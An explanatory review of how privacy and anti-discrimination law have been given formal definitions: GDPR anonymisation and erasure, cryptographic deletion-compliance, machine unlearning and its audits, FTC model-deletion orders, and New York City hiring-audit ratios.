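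*EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Board called the click data "highly unique" and suggested adding noise to them. Published accounts of the final order do not mention such noise, though the order includes other changes the Board requested, such as deleting timestamps. The lawyer Peter Craddock wrote on LinkedIn that the letter sidestepped a conflict with the general guidelines. *Anonymisation, Two Ways*, a commentary, also describes a tension, because the Board does not accept licences, audits and contractual bans as substitutes for changing the data.

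The Board's distinction is partly justified, because a recipient that must pass an independent audit every year is under more pressure to comply than one that has only signed a promise. The distinction also means that a hospital or an AI company cannot copy the figure of 1,000 and assume its own data are anonymous.

### The dispute over the definition of personal data

While the Board was drafting its guidelines, the Commission proposed changing the law those guidelines interpret. Its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 would have amended the GDPR to say that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The information would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient had such means.

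In February 2026, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the second part contradicted *EDPS v SRB*. In that case, the court had found that otherwise anonymous data can become personal when a holder makes them available to someone who can identify people. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the Commission's approach in a file dated 20 February. In October the Council decided to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament must also agree to any change.

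Companies and campaigners disagree about singling out as well. At a meeting the Board held in December 2025, some participants asked it to reconsider the criterion (EDPB, 2026). Others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because advertisers can use them to target individuals, even without knowing their names.

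## When has a system really deleted someone's data?

The GDPR's right to erasure is in Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as the law is formally called. An organisation must erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if any of six grounds applies:

- it no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for
- the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal ground
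- the person successfully objects to the processing
- the organisation processed the data unlawfully
- another law requires the erasure
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

There are five exceptions. An organisation may keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. If it has to erase data that it has made public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other organisations using the data about the request.

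The article does not define erasure or mention backups, logs or results computed from the data, such as an average or a trained model. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, which could mean that an organisation may keep the results. But some results contain much of the original data.

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities questioned 764 organisations about erasure. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that the organisations handled backups inconsistently, and suggests new guidance on what "without undue delay" means for a backup. Some organisations anonymised data instead of deleting it, using techniques that did not work well.

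### Leaving no trace

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) asks how an honest company could know whether it had really deleted someone's data. The paper assumes honesty because a dishonest company can always keep a secret copy. It also assumes the company has already decided to grant the request, so its definition does not cover the grounds and exceptions in Article 17.

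Their definition, *deletion-compliance*, requires that after a deletion, things look as if the person had never supplied the data. It involves the company, a person who asks for deletion (here called Alice) and everyone else. The others may be trying to catch the company out, and they may tell Alice what to do. The definition compares two runs of the same service:

1. In the *real run*, Alice gives the company some data and later asks it to delete all of them, while other people also use the service. The company carries out the deletion.
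2. In the *ideal run*, Alice never contacts the company. Everyone else is free to use the service as before.

An examiner then sees the company's memory and every message the other people exchanged with it, and tries to tell which run took place. If S is the company's memory, V is what everyone else saw, and D is any test that outputs 1 or 0, the requirement is

|Pr[D(S_real, V_real) = 1] − Pr[D(S_ideal, V_ideal) = 1]| ≤ error

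The error must be negligible, which here means that it shrinks very fast as the company uses longer random passwords. If a coin flip decides which run the examiner sees and the error is 0.01, the examiner can guess the run correctly at most 50.5 per cent of the time. The requirement must hold whatever Alice and the others do, as long as Alice passes no messages to the others.

Without that restriction, users could make proper deletion impossible. Suppose a company gives Alice a pseudonym computed from her name with a secret key, and she opens a second account under that pseudonym. If she deletes only the first account, the company can still recover her name from the second, but it cannot know that the two accounts are connected.

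### An honest deletion that fails

Suppose a club stores its members' records in a table with ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. The last digit of a member's phone number determines the slot, and if that slot is full, the program uses the next free one. This is a simple *hash table*, a common way to store data. Alice joins first, and her number ends in 3, so she gets slot 3. Bob's number also ends in 3, so he gets slot 4.

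Alice then asks the club to delete her record. The program erases her details but leaves a marker in slot 3 so that later searches continue past it. If the slot were simply emptied, a search for Bob would start there, find nothing and stop, and the program would report that he is not a member.

| Slot | Alice joined and then left | Alice never joined |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | empty | empty |
| 3 | "deleted" marker | Bob |
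| 4 | Bob | empty |

The club no longer has Alice's name or number, but an examiner can still tell the two runs apart with certainty. The marker shows that somebody left, and because slot 2 was never used, that person's number must have ended in 3. Removing the marker would not help, because Bob's position in slot 4 shows that slot 3 was full when he joined.

The remedy is *history independence*, which Daniele Micciancio introduced in 1997 and Moni Naor and Vanessa Teague developed in 2001. A data structure is history independent if its layout in memory depends only on its current contents and random choices, not on the operations that produced those contents. An alphabetical list of members has this property. If Alice and Bob are the only members and Alice leaves, the list contains only Bob, as if she had never joined. Keeping a long list in order is slow, but researchers have since designed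 fast history-independent hash tables.

Deletion requires access control as well as a good data structure. If a storage service shows Alice's file to anyone who types her name, a stranger can read it before she deletes it. Garg and colleagues therefore have the service give each user a random code, which the user needs to retrieve or delete the file.

Results computed from the data can also reveal that Alice took part. Suppose a group publishes a summary as soon as it has 1,000 volunteers. If 999 other people sign up, the summary is published only if Alice does too. The researchers propose choosing the threshold at random, for example between 1,001 and 2,000, so that the probability that her joining triggers the summary is at most 1 in 1,000. If the summary is also differentially private, the group can delete her record and leave the summary unchanged. The total error is then at most about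 ε + 1/1,000.

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.101 for one volunteer, which is far from negligible. If several volunteers ask for deletion independently, the proof multiplies the limit by their number. For ten volunteers, the limit is just over 1, which guarantees nothing.

### The message board problem

Suppose Alice posts on a public message board, Bob reads the post, and the board later deletes it at her request, leaving no trace in its memory. The board still fails the test because Bob saw a post in the real run that did not exist in the ideal run. Every public message board fails for this reason, however carefully it deletes posts.

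Deletion-compliance therefore also requires secrecy before the deletion. Since a company cannot know who will later ask for deletion, it has to keep every user's data secret from other users. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) shows that revealing a single bit is enough to violate deletion-compliance. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a service tells each new member whether the number of members is odd or even. If Alice is the only member when Bob joins, the service tells him "even". If she had not joined, it would tell him "odd".

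Garg and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that a company that reveals data can no longer ensure it is deleted everywhere. They offer a weaker version for companies that share data with others who also delete on request, such as a small storage firm that rents space from a larger one. The weaker version does not help a message board, because its readers have not agreed to delete data on request.

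### Deletion without secrecy

Godin and Lamontagne consider the secrecy requirement a design choice and propose *weak deletion-compliance*, which omits it. Their definition uses only the real run. A company meets it if a program, called a *simulator*, can produce output nearly indistinguishable from the company's final memory when given only the messages between the company and everyone except Alice. The company has then kept nothing about Alice that those messages do not already contain.

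For a message board, the simulator starts with an empty list, adds other people's posts, and removes the ones they deleted. If the board has deleted Alice's posts and uses a history-independent list, its actual memory will look the same as the simulator's list. Godin and Lamontagne prove that history independence is sufficient for a broad class of systems. They also prove that adding the secrecy requirement back gives the original definition, with a somewhat larger error.

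This version could be useful to auditors. A company could publish its simulator with its source code, and an auditor could run both and compare the results.

However, weak deletion-compliance lets a company keep anything that others have already seen. Godin and Lamontagne admit that a company could satisfy the definition by sending its entire memory to every user, but argue an honest company would not do this.

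Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) give a more ordinary example in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*. If a message board records who has read each post, it can keep Alice's post forever once Bob has read it, because the simulator can copy the post from Bob's messages. Godin and Lamontagne's board has to delete the post only because it does not track readers. It is hard to see why a person's right to erasure should depend on whether a website records who has read a post.

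### Deletion as control

Cohen and Smith's team, which includes Vasudevan from the 2020 paper, proposes a third definition. Under *deletion as control*, a company may use and share Alice's data before she asks for deletion. Afterwards, its memory and behaviour must not depend on her data, except where the data have already influenced what other people did. The test has three steps:

1. Run the service with Alice until the company has processed her deletion request, and record every message that other people sent to the company.
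2. Run the service again without Alice, and send the company exactly the same messages from the other people, whatever it replies.
3. Compare the company's memory at the end of the two runs.

If Bob copied Alice's post and published it himself, his message is part of the recording. His copy therefore appears in both runs and the board may keep it. Alice's own post appears only in the first run, so the board must delete it even if thousands of people have read it.

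Many programs make random choices, so two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to Alice. The definition therefore allows the second run to use different random choices, as long as they are about as likely as the ordinary ones. In effect, the company must be able to plausibly explain what is in its system's memory without involving Alice.

For example, suppose a company starts with a secret random digit, adds a digit from each user, and keeps only the last digit of the total. If it starts with 3, Alice adds 4 and Bob adds 5, the total is 12 and the company stores 2. Without Alice, it would also have stored 2 if it had started with 7, which was just as likely as 3. The company can ignore Alice's deletion request and still pass, because the stored digit reveals nothing about her.

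"About as likely" means that the probabilities satisfy the same inequality, with ε and δ, that defines differential privacy. The two memories must also match with probability at least 1 − δ.

A company can also satisfy the definition while ignoring later deletion requests if it trains a model with differential privacy and then erases the training data. Thudi and colleagues object that unlearning is not well defined if a company can meet the definition by doing nothing. Cohen and colleagues disagree, because if one person has almost no influence on a result, there is almost nothing to remove.

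Their answer works for one person when ε is small, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of people who request deletion. With ε = 0.1 for each person, a group of 100 has a combined ε of 10, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. Even if everyone in the training data requested deletion, the company could keep a working model, whereas definitions of machine unlearning generally require the model to resemble one trained without the deleted data. Cohen and colleagues point out that the GDPR gives rights to individuals, not groups. They add that the right to erasure would not cover the results if these counted as anonymous.

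### The three definitions compared

The first two rows below assume history-independent storage. The fourth and fifth assume that the organisation sends its statistics to everyone and erases the original records.

| What the organisation does | Deletion-compliance | Weak deletion-compliance | Deletion as control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores private files and erases them on request | Passes | Passes | Passes |
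| Runs a public message board and erases posts on request | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Records who reads each post and keeps the ones that others have read | Fails | Can pass | Fails |
| Publishes differentially private statistics and never updates them | Can pass, with some error | Can pass | Can pass |
| Publishes exact statistics and never updates them | Fails | Can pass | Fails |
| Keeps a backup of private data after it has processed the request | Fails | Fails | Fails |
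| Keeps a record that Alice asked for deletion | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Deletion-compliance fits Article 17 if erasure means restoring the situation that would have existed had the person never supplied the data. This aim is sensible for a hospital or a private storage service, but it is too strict as a general reading, because the article also applies to organisations that have made data public and requires only reasonable steps to inform others. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition covers derived information, while they read the GDPR as requiring deletion only of the data themselves.

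Weak deletion-compliance fits a reading of the law in which an organisation must erase only what it has not disclosed to others, but Article 17 has no such limit. A website cannot refuse to erase a post merely because someone has read it, although the exception for freedom of expression may sometimes apply. The definition is more useful for finding failures than for confirming compliance, because an organisation that fails it has usually kept something it should at least have to justify keeping.

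Deletion as control comes closest to the legal text. It stops future use without treating earlier use as a violation, which also fits Article 7. But it omits Article 17's requirement that organisations tell others about the request when they have made the data public.

Deletion as control is also harder to apply to a company with several systems, such as a website, a billing database and an analytics service. Godin and Lamontagne prove that separate systems that each satisfy their definition also satisfy it together, and that the systems' errors add up. Cohen and colleagues have a proof for deletion as control only when all but one of the systems meet a much stronger condition.

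The last row of the table shows that all three definitions can be stricter than regulators want. The EDPB recommends that organisations assign responsibility for recording erasure requests, but keeping a record of Alice's request can conflict with the definitions because the record would not exist if she had never used the service. Garg and colleagues suggest a variant that would let a company record that it deleted something, but not what it deleted.

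A similar problem affects *crypto-shredding*, in which a company encrypts each file with a separate key and deletes the file by destroying that key. This could erase a file from every backup at once. Nobody can read what remains, but it still takes up space, so an examiner can tell that a file once existed. Godin and Lamontagne agree that this method ought to count as deletion and suggest giving the simulator the length of Alice's messages without their contents. They did not adopt the change because it would have made their definition impossible to compare with the original.

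In another respect, all three definitions are narrower than Article 17. They cover data that Alice supplied, while the article covers personal data "concerning" her, whoever supplied it. If Bob posts a photograph of Alice, she may have a right to have it erased, but none of the definitions requires the board to delete it. The definitions are closer to California's privacy law, which gives consumers a right to have a business delete information it collected from them.

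The EU right grew out of a case about information that came from someone else. In *Google v Costeja*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a search engine may have to remove certain links from its results. Google removes such a link only from searches for the person's name, which makes the information harder to find but doesn't erase it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that neither their definition nor the earlier ones can represent this partial protection, because none of them measures how much effort a search would take.

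## Can a person's data be erased from a trained model?

When Alice asks a company to delete her data, it can erase her row in a database, but a trained model has no such row. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each starting from the result of the previous one, so Alice's record may have slightly changed every parameter. If the company erases her record but keeps the model, it continues to use whatever the model learned from her data.

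*Machine unlearning* originally meant removing the influence of chosen training data from a model, ideally without retraining it from scratch. Language model researchers now also use the term for methods that only stop a model from mentioning something.

### The standard definition

Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order, so two models trained on the same data will differ. An unlearned model therefore does not have to match one particular retrained model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning in terms of probabilities. Suppose a company trains a model on everyone's data and then unlearns Alice's. Under this definition, known as *exact unlearning*, the company must be exactly as likely to end up with any given model as if it had trained without her data from the start.

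*Approximate unlearning* allows a small difference. One common version borrows the inequality from differential privacy. If U is the unlearned model and R is a model retrained without Alice's data, then for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept any reasonable measure of difference as long as it compares the model with one retrained without the data.

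Like deletion-compliance, this definition is based on a hypothetical world in which Alice never supplied her data, but it covers only the model, not the company's logs and backups. It is also stricter. Cohen and colleagues were willing to let a company train with differential privacy and then ignore deletion requests, but Bourtoule and colleagues reject this because each record would still have a small influence on the model.

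### Retraining in pieces

The simplest way to satisfy the exact definition is to delete the model and train a new one without Alice's data. This is practical for a small model, but a company can't repeat months of training for every erasure request.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the training data into separate parts, or *shards*, and training a small model on each. The system combines the small models' outputs by vote to produce each answer. Alice's record is in only one shard, so the company has to retrain only that shard's model.

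Suppose a company has 100,000 records in 20 shards of 5,000. For one request, it retrains on 4,999 records instead of 99,999, which is 20 times cheaper. If it collects K requests and handles them together, the expected number of records it has to retrain on is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

where N is the number of records and S the number of shards. The term (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that all K requests miss a particular shard, which the company can then leave alone.

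| Requests handled together | Records to retrain on, without shards | With 20 shards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,999 | 4,999 | 20 times cheaper |
| 5 | 99,995 | about 22,600 | 4.4 times |
| 20 | 99,980 | about 64,100 | 1.6 times |
| 60 | 99,940 | about 95,300 | 1.05 times |

At three requests per shard, nearly every shard contains somebody who wants to leave, and the saving has almost disappeared.

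The company can shorten retraining a little more by adding each shard's data in stages and storing a copy of the parameters before each stage. If Alice's record was added at stage 30, retraining can start from the copy made just before that stage. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 stages each. Unlearning was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 categories of image, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. Accuracy fell by about 19 points, even when the right category only had to be among the model's top five guesses, because each small model had seen too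 few examples of each category.

In another test, starting from a model already trained on public data removed most of this loss. But the shards then cover only the data added later, so to erase someone's photograph from the public data, the company would still have to retrain the starting model.

The saving from sharding depends on the number of deletion requests per shard, not on the share of the data they affect. Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that deletion requests affect only about one record in a million. At that rate, a company with a billion records would receive 1,000 requests. If it handled them together, it would need more than 330 shards to save anything worthwhile, and accuracy tends to fall as the number of shards rises. Later researchers have found better ways to divide the data, but according to *Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026), a survey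 of the field, the basic trade-off remains.

A company also has to choose this design before training, because nobody can add it to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

### The same model with and without Alice

Other methods change the finished parameters directly. One, called amnesiac machine learning, records how much each batch of data changed the parameters and later subtracts the changes from batches that included Alice's data. This is fast, but it doesn't correct the later training steps, which started from parameters her data had already altered. Researchers have often judged such methods by how close the resulting parameters are to those of a retrained model.

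*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that no test of the parameters can show that a company has unlearned anything. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of records. The training program calculates a change to the parameters from each record in a batch, then applies the average. Suppose a model has only one parameter. If the program calculates an increase of 2 from Alice's record and 6 from Bob's, it raises the parameter by 4. Carol's and Dan's records give increases of 3 and 5, which also average 4. The parameter ends up with the same value whichever pair the program used.

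A dishonest company could exploit this. Suppose an auditor asks for a training log that lists the batch used at each step and the parameters before and after it, then repeats some of the steps to check that the batches produce the recorded parameters. The company replaces each batch in its original log that contains Alice's record with a batch that doesn't contain it but has almost the same average effect. The log now describes a model trained without Alice's record, although the company has not changed the model. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

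Forging provably becomes easier as batches grow. If a batch contains b records drawn independently from the same population, the variance of its average is proportional to 1/b. Two very large batches will therefore almost always have nearly the same effect, even if they share no records. In an experiment with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, each substitute was the best of a set of randomly drawn batches. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitutes led to parameters only about 0.000001 away from the recorded ones.

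Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. Differential privacy is defined as a property of a mechanism rather than its output for the same reason. Their result rules out tests based only on the finished parameters, but it is a weaker objection to the definition based on probabilities. A company that does nothing can't meet that definition merely by showing that some unusual choice of batches could have produced the same model without Alice. Ordinary training without her would have to produce it just as often. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could rig its choice of batches until the probabilities matched, but it would then be using a different training procedure from the one in the definition.

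### What an auditor has to inspect

An auditor therefore needs evidence that the unlearning procedure would remove a record's influence if followed, and that the company followed it. For sharded training, it is easy to show that the procedure would work. Showing that the company followed it requires the code, the assignment of records to shards, and proof that the company retrained the right shard on the right data.

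How much an auditor can trust a training log depends on how accurate forgeries can be. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared forging errors with the small differences produced when an honest person repeats a training step on another computer. Those differences occur because computers may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets a strict limit on error would catch the known attacks. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a proof that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly chosen record almost never works as a substitute, so a forger would have to construct one deliberately.

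These results show that forgery is a smaller practical threat than Thudi and colleagues' experiment suggested. Testing the parameters alone is still not enough, because the auditor needs the complete log and a better forgery might pass. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a perfect forgery may be computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

Thudi and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs to show that a company carried out a particular computation. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes such a system, with defences against two known ways of finding substitute batches. Such a proof lets a company keep its data secret, but Thudi and colleagues warn that it would not be enough. A company could carry out the computation as claimed but on forged data, so the auditor must also know where the data came from.

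### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 researchers in computer science, law and policy, distinguish between two goals. *Removal* means that the chosen data have no influence on the parameters. *Output suppression* makes a model, or the system around it, less likely to produce certain content. A developer can suppress content by training the model further or by adding a filter that checks its answers. They identify five mismatches between what people expect from unlearning and what the methods can do:

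1. **Suppression does not replace removal.** A filter can stop a chatbot from giving out Alice's phone number while the parameters still encode it. If a law requires the company to remove the number from the model, a filter is unlikely to be enough.
2. **Removal does not guarantee suppression.** A model retrained without Alice's number has still learned what phone numbers look like and may generate hers. Likewise, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and overlook photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything about comics, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but would destroy much else.
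3. **A model is not the same as its outputs.** Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's record but keeps those of many similar patients. A user who enters the patient's address and a few other details may still get a correct guess about that person's health.
4. **Outputs are not the same as their uses.** Someone can put a harmless-looking answer to a harmful purpose, and no change to the model can control what people do with its answers.
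5. **Unlearning has side effects.** Removing some facts can change a model's answers about apparently unrelated ones, and a filter for Spiderman may also block parodies and other superheroes in similar colours.

The image generator CommonCanvas is an example of the second mismatch. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included photographs people had taken of the character.

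The fourth would apply to almost any technology. The third matters more for privacy law because it raises the same disagreement as the smoking study. Dwork and Roth, like the EDPB in its 2026 draft, would not count a guess based on other patients' data as a leak from the missing record. But Bogen and colleagues report that California's regulators treat inferred information as personal when a business uses it to build a profile of someone. Retraining the model could therefore satisfy a request to delete the patient's record, while the new model could still produce information that the patient has rights over.

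### What current methods achieve on large models

Most methods that researchers now call unlearning for language models are forms of suppression. Yoon and colleagues describe some that train the model to make particular sentences less likely or to answer "I don't know" to certain questions, and others that scramble its internal response to a topic or replace one fact with another. None of these methods generally guarantees that the resulting model resembles one retrained without the data.

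The usual tests also do not check whether a model behaves like one retrained without the deleted material. Researchers typically ask questions about that material and count wrong answers or refusals as success. But the retrained model might still answer some questions correctly using what it learned from other data. A model that refuses every question would score better on this test, even though it behaves less like the retrained model.

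Some benchmarks are more rigorous. TOFU, for example, compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to right and wrong answers. However, Yoon and colleagues found that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model. The comparison is practical in a small experiment, but for a large commercial model it requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

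Suppressed information is often easy to recover. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which researchers recovered it by rewording a question or asking it in another language. In others, the information came back after a little more training, or after *quantisation*, a routine step that stores each parameter with less precision to save memory. Someone who downloads a model might therefore undo the deletion without meaning to.

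A model may keep a skill it learned from a text even after it can no longer reproduce the text. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and then has to make the model unlearn them. If the model can no longer repeat those solutions but still solves similar problems, it would pass the usual tests. Under the standard definition of unlearning, whether the developer has succeeded depends on whether a model trained without the solutions would have had the same skill.

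Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match retraining. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that existing methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning. The mathematical guarantees for approximate unlearning offer little help with large models. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all of them for simpler models, such as those that sort images into categories. As of 2026, retraining is still the main way to be certain that particular data have no influence on a large model.

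### Does Article 17 apply to the parameters?

Papers on unlearning often assume that the GDPR's right to erasure covers trained models as well as training data. Bogen and colleagues say this is still very much open to debate. They also consider it extreme to make a company delete a whole model because of one request, since thousands of other people's data would usually have influenced the model too.

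The answer depends largely on whether the model contains personal data. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, national authorities decide this case by case, and the 2026 draft would have them apply its No Inference criterion. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, so Alice could ask the company to erase her record from its training files but not from the model. If the model is not anonymous, she has a much stronger argument that Article 17 covers it. Under the opinion, an authority may also, in some cases, order a developer that processed the training data unlawfully to erase the model itself.

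Whether Article 17 applies to a model therefore depends more on whether the model is anonymous than on which records it was trained on. A model trained on Alice's record could fall outside Article 17 if nobody can learn anything about her from it, though exact unlearning would still require the company to remove the record's influence. Conversely, a model retrained without the record she supplied could still contain personal data about her from a newspaper article or a friend's post.

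If Article 17 does apply to a model, the right method depends on what erasure is supposed to achieve:

| Legal aim | Retraining without the data | Output suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using data that a person no longer agrees to share | Achieves this if the company finds every copy | Does not achieve this |
| Stop the model from revealing the data to users | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely, though users may find a way round |
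| Stop guesses about a person based on similar people | Does not achieve this | May block some of them |
| Answer a request within a few weeks | Seldom practical for a large model | Usually practical |

Finding every copy of someone's data is difficult because companies seldom organise training data by person. If Alice asks an image company to remove pictures of her, the company has to search billions of images with software that makes mistakes. It must also decide whether to remove family photographs and pictures where she is only in the background. The mathematical definition assumes an exact list of records to remove and doesn't specify how to compile it.

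Suppression has some legal support. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google could comply with a removal request by hiding links from searches in EU member states, rather than worldwide. The ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues see this as the closest legal parallel to output suppression. They expect authorities to judge such measures by whether the effort was reasonable and how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. However, a filter may need to keep Alice's phone number to recognise and block it, which conflicts with a duty to erase the number.

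Deadlines also give companies a reason to suppress data instead of removing it from the model. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. Some laws make exceptions when deletion would take disproportionate effort, so a court might accept a filter because retraining would cost too much. The company would then have met its legal duty without unlearning the data in the mathematical sense.

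### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a simpler approach. In several cases it has required companies to delete models built with data they should not have used, a remedy called *algorithmic disgorgement*. Mintz (2024), a law firm, traces the remedy to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data illegally. The FTC ordered the company to delete any algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data.

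A 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, applied the remedy to facial recognition. According to the FTC, the company had told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. The FTC also said Everalbum had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement gave the company 90 days to delete its "Affected Work Product". Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) quote the definition, which covers any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. Inside Privacy describes a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that similarly covered models and algorithms derived from customers' images.

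These orders are not mathematical, but their basic test is quite precise: if the company used any of the data to develop a model, it must delete the model. The test concerns the model's history, while the standard definition of unlearning compares the model with one that the company could have trained without the data. The two can give different answers:

| What the company does | Exact unlearning | Everalbum's order, read literally |
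|---|---|---|
| Deletes the model and trains a new one without the data | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Adjusts the old model until it closely resembles a retrained one | Not satisfied, though approximate unlearning may be | Not satisfied |
| Keeps a differentially private model trained partly on the data | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Adds a filter to the old model | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
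| Retrains only the shards that contained the data | Satisfied | Probably satisfied for the untouched shards, less clear for the system as a whole |

The FTC's wording can be over-inclusive if the aim is only to protect privacy, since a company could have to delete a model because of one improperly obtained photo among ten million, even if that photo had no noticeable effect on the model. But the remedy also stops a company from profiting from data it took unlawfully, and ignoring how much each photo contributed makes sense for that purpose. Regulators also don't have to choose ε or assess an unlearning method.

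A company ordered to delete a model could keep it and claim to have trained it on other photos. An inspector could not disprove this from the parameters alone. In practice, the FTC relies on companies' records and on what they certify.

Such a deletion can come years after a company receives the data. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to the AI company Clarifai, which used them to train facial recognition models. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai then said it had deleted three million photos and the models trained on them. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and OkCupid paid no financial penalty.

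The FTC may order fewer deletions in future. Law360 reports that on the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". He did not rule them out, but said a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

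## What happened when discrimination and copyright were given formulas?

US employment law often starts from results, unlike a deletion order, which depends on how a company made its model. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer's software selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 60 and 40 per cent, a ratio of 40/60, or 0.67.

Under guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". Software with a ratio of 0.67 falls below that threshold, but this alone does not make it illegal. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces much of this law, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". The employer can defend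 the software by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

There are good reasons to treat the ratio only as evidence. It doesn't account for the number of applicants. If the software passes six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, the same as if it passes 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. Chance could easily explain the first gap but would almost never explain the second. The ratio also doesn't compare rejection rates. If 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women pass, the ratio is an acceptable 0.83, but the software rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

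The guideline may soon be rescinded. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the 1978 guidelines' approach conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and the federal personnel office dropped its references to the guidelines from 31 July. The EEOC plans to rescind at least part of them. National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Title VII's own provisions on disparate impact, which only Congress can change.

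### New York's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor calculate the ratios every year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though other discrimination laws still apply.

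For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent could therefore publish ratios close to 1 and still interview hardly any women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules also largely leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

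For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders cannot tell which of them has to publish an audit.

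Employers also have a reason to decide that the law does not cover them, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost far more than the fines for not publishing, which they put at no more than $547,500 a year. This may be why 96 per cent of the ratios they collected were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, all they could find up to November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. In 54 per cent, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to consider when identifying the highest rate.

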